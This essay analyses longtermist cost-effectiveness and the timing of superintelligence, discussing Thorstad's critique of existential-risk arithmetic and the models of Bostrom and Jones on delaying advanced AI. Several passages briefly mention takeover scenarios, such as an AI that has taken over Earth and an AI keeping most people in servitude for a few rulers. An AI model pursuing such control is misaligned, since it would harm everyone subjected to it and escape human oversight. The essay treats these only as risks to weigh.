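If the risk is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century. If the risk were only 0.2% per century, a cut of one-tenth of a percentage point would be worth half a century, ten times as much for a tenth of the reduction. A given reduction in this century's risk is therefore worth less when the risk is high and persistent, because the people it saves will probably have few successors. People who believe that the danger is great tend to conclude the opposite.

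More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half as much as the present century, instead of a tenth as much. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century if all centuries have equal value. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the model to Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population. A constant 20% risk reduces that estimate from 10^14 lives to forty billion.

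Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay near ten billion. Fertility is already below replacement level in most rich countries, and the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66 births per woman worldwide, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Nobody can confidently forecast birth rates over thousands of years, but the large estimates assume that populations will grow to fill the space available, and birth rates in rich countries no longer fit that assumption.

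Still, five centuries are enough to affect the comparison with bednets. At ten billion lives per century, fifty billion people would live in that time, about six times the number alive now. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, $1 billion would then save 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, which is cheaper than bednets. If Thorstad's objection is right, the advantage over bednets is no longer astronomical, though a modest one may remain.

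The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is in a dangerous period because it has powerful technology it has not yet learned to control, and that the risk will drop sharply if it gets through. Thorstad agrees that this would restore much of the value. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries, 160 times the figure for constant risk. A value this high requires both a short dangerous period and a very low later risk. If the later risk is 1%, the same action is worth 1.6 centuries. If the later risk is 0.1% but the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, it is worth 0.4.

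The table applies these assumptions to AI safety, with ten billion lives per century. The middle column uses Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate. The left and right columns assume a 5% chance of catastrophe. Spending $1 billion removes 0.01% of that risk in the left column and 1% in the right.

| Cost per life saved if $1 billion lowers the risk by | 0.0005 points | 0.001 points | 0.05 points |
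|---|---|---|---|
| Only present people count | $25,000 | $12,500 | $250 |
| Future people count, 20% risk in every century | $4,000 | $2,000 | $40 |
| Future people count, 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | $25 | $12.50 | $0.25 |

If the dangerous period is short, AI safety beats bednets in every column, and the dispute about diminishing returns hardly matters.

Thorstad finds the arguments for such a drop in risk weak. The astronomer Carl Sagan, and later Ord, hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail why it should or how that would make extinction so much less likely. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear AI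 or engineered viruses fear the technology itself. Settling other planets would do little to protect against an AI that had taken over the Earth. It would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural existential risks this century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks.

He leaves out the possibility most relevant to AI, which is that a superintelligent system might end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. Anyone who takes lock-in seriously already thinks AI could make a society extraordinarily stable, and whatever would keep a tyranny in place for a million years might also protect a good society. If no society can become that stable, longtermists have less to gain from survival but also less to fear from lock-in, because a regime with a 20% chance of extinction each century would probably not last long either.

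Thorstad's critics also argue that doubt about the time of perils is not enough to support his conclusion. According to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the conclusion follows only if the chance of ever bringing the risk close to zero is itself close to zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give survival for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability. The arithmetic supports the critics up to a point. A 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries adds eight centuries to the value of surviving this one, more than the five that constant risk allows. But as that chance gets smaller, the case begins to depend on improbable futures of enormous size, and anyone who finds such reasoning fanatical will object again.

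None of this affects the value of saving people who are alive today. Thorstad himself accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough that its benefits to them alone would justify it.

### Caring about some of the future

Most people's concern extends beyond those alive today, but not a million years ahead. One reader of the forum post on longtermism thought that concern for grandchildren and perhaps great-grandchildren would justify most of what longtermists fund, and that concern for the next thousand years would justify nearly all of the rest. Counting even one future generation nearly doubled optimal spending in Jones's model.

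Two more generations of eight billion people would triple the number of lives at stake. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate would then come to about $4,200 per life, almost the same as for nets in the Congo. But this calculation depends on counting it as a loss if the grandchildren are never born, which people with a person-affecting view reject. They can still want to spare the grandchildren a dictatorship, because in that case the grandchildren will exist and suffer under it.

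People can also give everyone some weight but give their contemporaries more. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that reasonable favouritism of this kind would defeat their argument. With 10^14 future lives they are right, because AI safety would still do more good per dollar than bednets even if a future person counted for a thousandth as much as a present one. Their argument is less secure when this favouritism is combined with Thorstad's objection. If the risk stays at 20% per century and future people count for a tenth as much as present ones, the cautious estimate gives a price of about $8,200 per life, which is more than it costs to save a life with bednets.

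Other reasons for preventing extinction concern the past. Ord has argued that people alive today inherited their language, knowledge and institutions from some ten thousand generations. They can't give those generations anything in return, but they can meet their obligation by passing the inheritance on. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second many times worse. Part of his reason was that future people would never live, but the second war would also end every family and culture and leave every long human project unfinished. These losses don't depend on how many people might have lived, so they are no smaller under Thorstad's model. For the same reason, a donor can't use them to work out how many bednets a given reduction in the risk is worth.

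## If only existing people count, should advanced AI be delayed?

The safety research in Jones's spending model takes money, but delaying advanced AI may also lead to deaths from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Almost all of those harmed by the delay would be people alive today. If the medicine arrives thirty years late, later generations will still have it, but many people now living will be dead. Someone who cares only about existing people therefore has reason both to fear advanced AI and to hurry it along.

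### Launch now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it, and Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will also die if nobody does.

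His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (just over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

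(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold drops to 33%. It rises to 67% if those 60 years are twice as good as life today.

The 97% figure has attracted a lot of attention, but it has little bearing on delay. Few people want to give up superintelligence for ever. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom reads them, seem to favour building it eventually.

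### How long to wait

In Bostrom's second model, people can delay launching advanced AI while researchers make it safer. Each year of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion. Everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before the launch and a 1-in-1,400 chance in each year after a successful one.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year reduces it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and they lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which also comes to 2 points. The gain and the loss are about equal, so a long wait isn't worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting removes 5 points and costs only 1.25, so people should wait. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

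(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). With Bostrom's numbers, this comes to 18.6%. A selection of his results shows how much the wait depends on the speed of safety progress and on pure time preference:

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% initial risk | 20% risk, 3% discount rate | 50% initial risk | 50% risk, 3% discount rate |
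|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the extra 1,360 years are far away, while the danger of dying in the launch is close. This effect weakens, and can reverse, if life after a successful launch is much better than life now. If life after launch is twice as good, with the discount rate still at 3%, a 20% risk falling by 10% a year no longer justifies any wait, and a 50% risk justifies waiting 6.7 years. When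 Bostrom also assumes that each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the waits become 1.1 and 8.4 years.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before artificial general intelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore models a burst of progress at that point, with the risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, and more slowly after that. Together, the two fast periods cut the risk almost in half.

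In Bostrom's model, if such a system were available today with a 20% or 50% risk, the best pause before full deployment would be 1.3 years. At 80% it would be 6.3 years. If the system were still five years away but people could speed up its development, the best choice in the 20% and 50% cases would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

The advice to hurry depends on how well the later pause works. Bostrom thinks the least dangerous kind is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would require rivals or governments to cooperate. He also says pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early may exhaust the public's patience. A national ban with a military exemption could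 move the work into secret programmes. A ban on training new systems while chips and algorithms keep improving could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, and a global ban might never end.

Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It also leaves out what he calls the impersonal perspective, which counts future people who may or may not come into existence. He opens the version he posted online with a warning that the best timeline overall also depends on other important factors.

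### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom's earlier work shows how much this omission matters. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took the impersonal perspective, and he now summarises it as showing that, in theory, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 62 million a year. A generous assumption is that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day of its launch. On that assumption, if only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, a rough calculation suggests that a year's delay is justified when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. Counting two more generations of the same size lowers this threshold to about 0.25 points. If 10^14 future lives count as well, the threshold is 0.00006 points for a year's delay and 0.006 points for a century's delay at 62 million deaths a year.

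The same death toll also casts doubt on the short waits in Bostrom's timing model. The model assumes that 2.5% of the world's population dies each year, but sixty-two million deaths is only 0.75%. The 2.5% comes from dividing one by an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. The model counts many of those deaths too early, so it overstates deaths in the first years of waiting more than threefold.

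With a death rate of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula, people should launch advanced AI when the risk has fallen to about 6% instead of 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, but even at 1% the best wait is more than eight years. So on these assumptions, people who care only about the living should want a delay of roughly a decade.

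### Wealth or longer life

Longer life accounts for most of the reason to hurry, and greater wealth would justify much less risk. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In the main example of the 2023 working paper, Jones supposes that the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. The answer depends on risk aversion, here a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

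| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, they should stop when it reaches ten. With the same growth and a 2% risk, they should stop at five, which Americans have already passed, so they should not use the AI at all. At a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount to the value of being alive.

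A cure for cancer differs from a gain in wealth because it gives people more years of life, which extinction would take away. If AI halved death rates, people with a risk aversion of 3 should accept an extinction risk of about 25%, compared with 2% if AI only made them richer.

Population size and the discount rate both cancel out of Jones's basic model. Future people would share the wealth and the danger, so counting them makes no difference. They matter much more if waiting can make AI safer, because they can then have the benefits later at a lower risk, and only people alive today miss out. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. A 2025 correction to the code showed that some pauses are worthwhile.

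### Would AI deliver the medicine?

A reader commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the 1,400-year figure seemed arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The exact number has a fairly small effect on the best wait unless AI adds few years of life. In the example with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, lowering life expectancy after launch to 200 years would lengthen the best wait from eight months to two and a half years. If AI adds only 20 years, the wait is nearly 11 years, even with Bostrom's high death rate.

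Another reader objected that people might get longer lives without superintelligence. The paper calculates that if death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as general AI existed, but before anyone fully deployed it, the best pause for a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. It doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, though it assigns detailed rates to safety research. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them), would be a reason to wait longer, but added that longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

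The model may also overestimate how quickly and widely people would benefit after a launch. Bostrom expects medical discoveries from AI that falls just short of general intelligence to save few lives at first, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time. Yet in his timing model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. He also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. One reader pointed out that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, average life expectancy would hardly change, and nobody else would have any reason to accept the risk.

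The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Several readers worried about an AI that obeys a few powerful people and keeps everyone else in servitude. The life-extending medicine that gives existing people a reason to hurry would also give them a stake in preventing a lasting dictatorship, because they could live under it for much longer. How long it lasts beyond the first 80 years hardly matters to people with 40 years left, but it would matter a great deal to people who could live for 1,400.

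### What existing people want

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's calculation counts only the length and quality of people's own lives. Most people also want their children to be happy and the world to go on, and these are wishes of people who already exist. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of what might be a more complex view, not defending the person-affecting stance as correct. He agreed that concern for children favours waiting but said concern for ageing parents favours haste, and in the paper he guesses that the two roughly cancel out. He set aside the wish for humanity to continue, leaving it for a possible later analysis of existential risk.

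Even modest concern for future generations can change the result. One reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk of extinction from advanced AI started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years to launch it instead of eight months. They would expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, but the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

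Readers disagreed about how much people care about humanity's future. One cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another pointed to nuclear waste rules that cover hundreds of years. Neither example shows whether people would accept a later cure for their own diseases for the sake of humanity's survival.

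### Who may take the risk?

Unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery, whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, and people's interests conflict. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay further. But a 20-year-old could wait two decades for a safer launch and still expect to be alive when it happens.

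The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of ignoring consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step, though he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He also calls Bostrom's statement that he is considering only existing people a "deniability clause", which lets him disown reckless advice as the mere result of a calculation. Bostrom had already conceded to Kulveit that people might well quote the paper carelessly. On who decides, he answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, and that the actual decision will probably not come from an ideal process anyway.

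Another reader tested the simple model with a different bargain, killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as when everyone shares a 97% risk of dying, yet almost anyone would find the bargain monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model can be used only to work out when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead. His reply explains why the bargain could be wrong even if the launch is not. But a failed launch would be worse than the bargain in one respect, because it would leave no survivors to have children.
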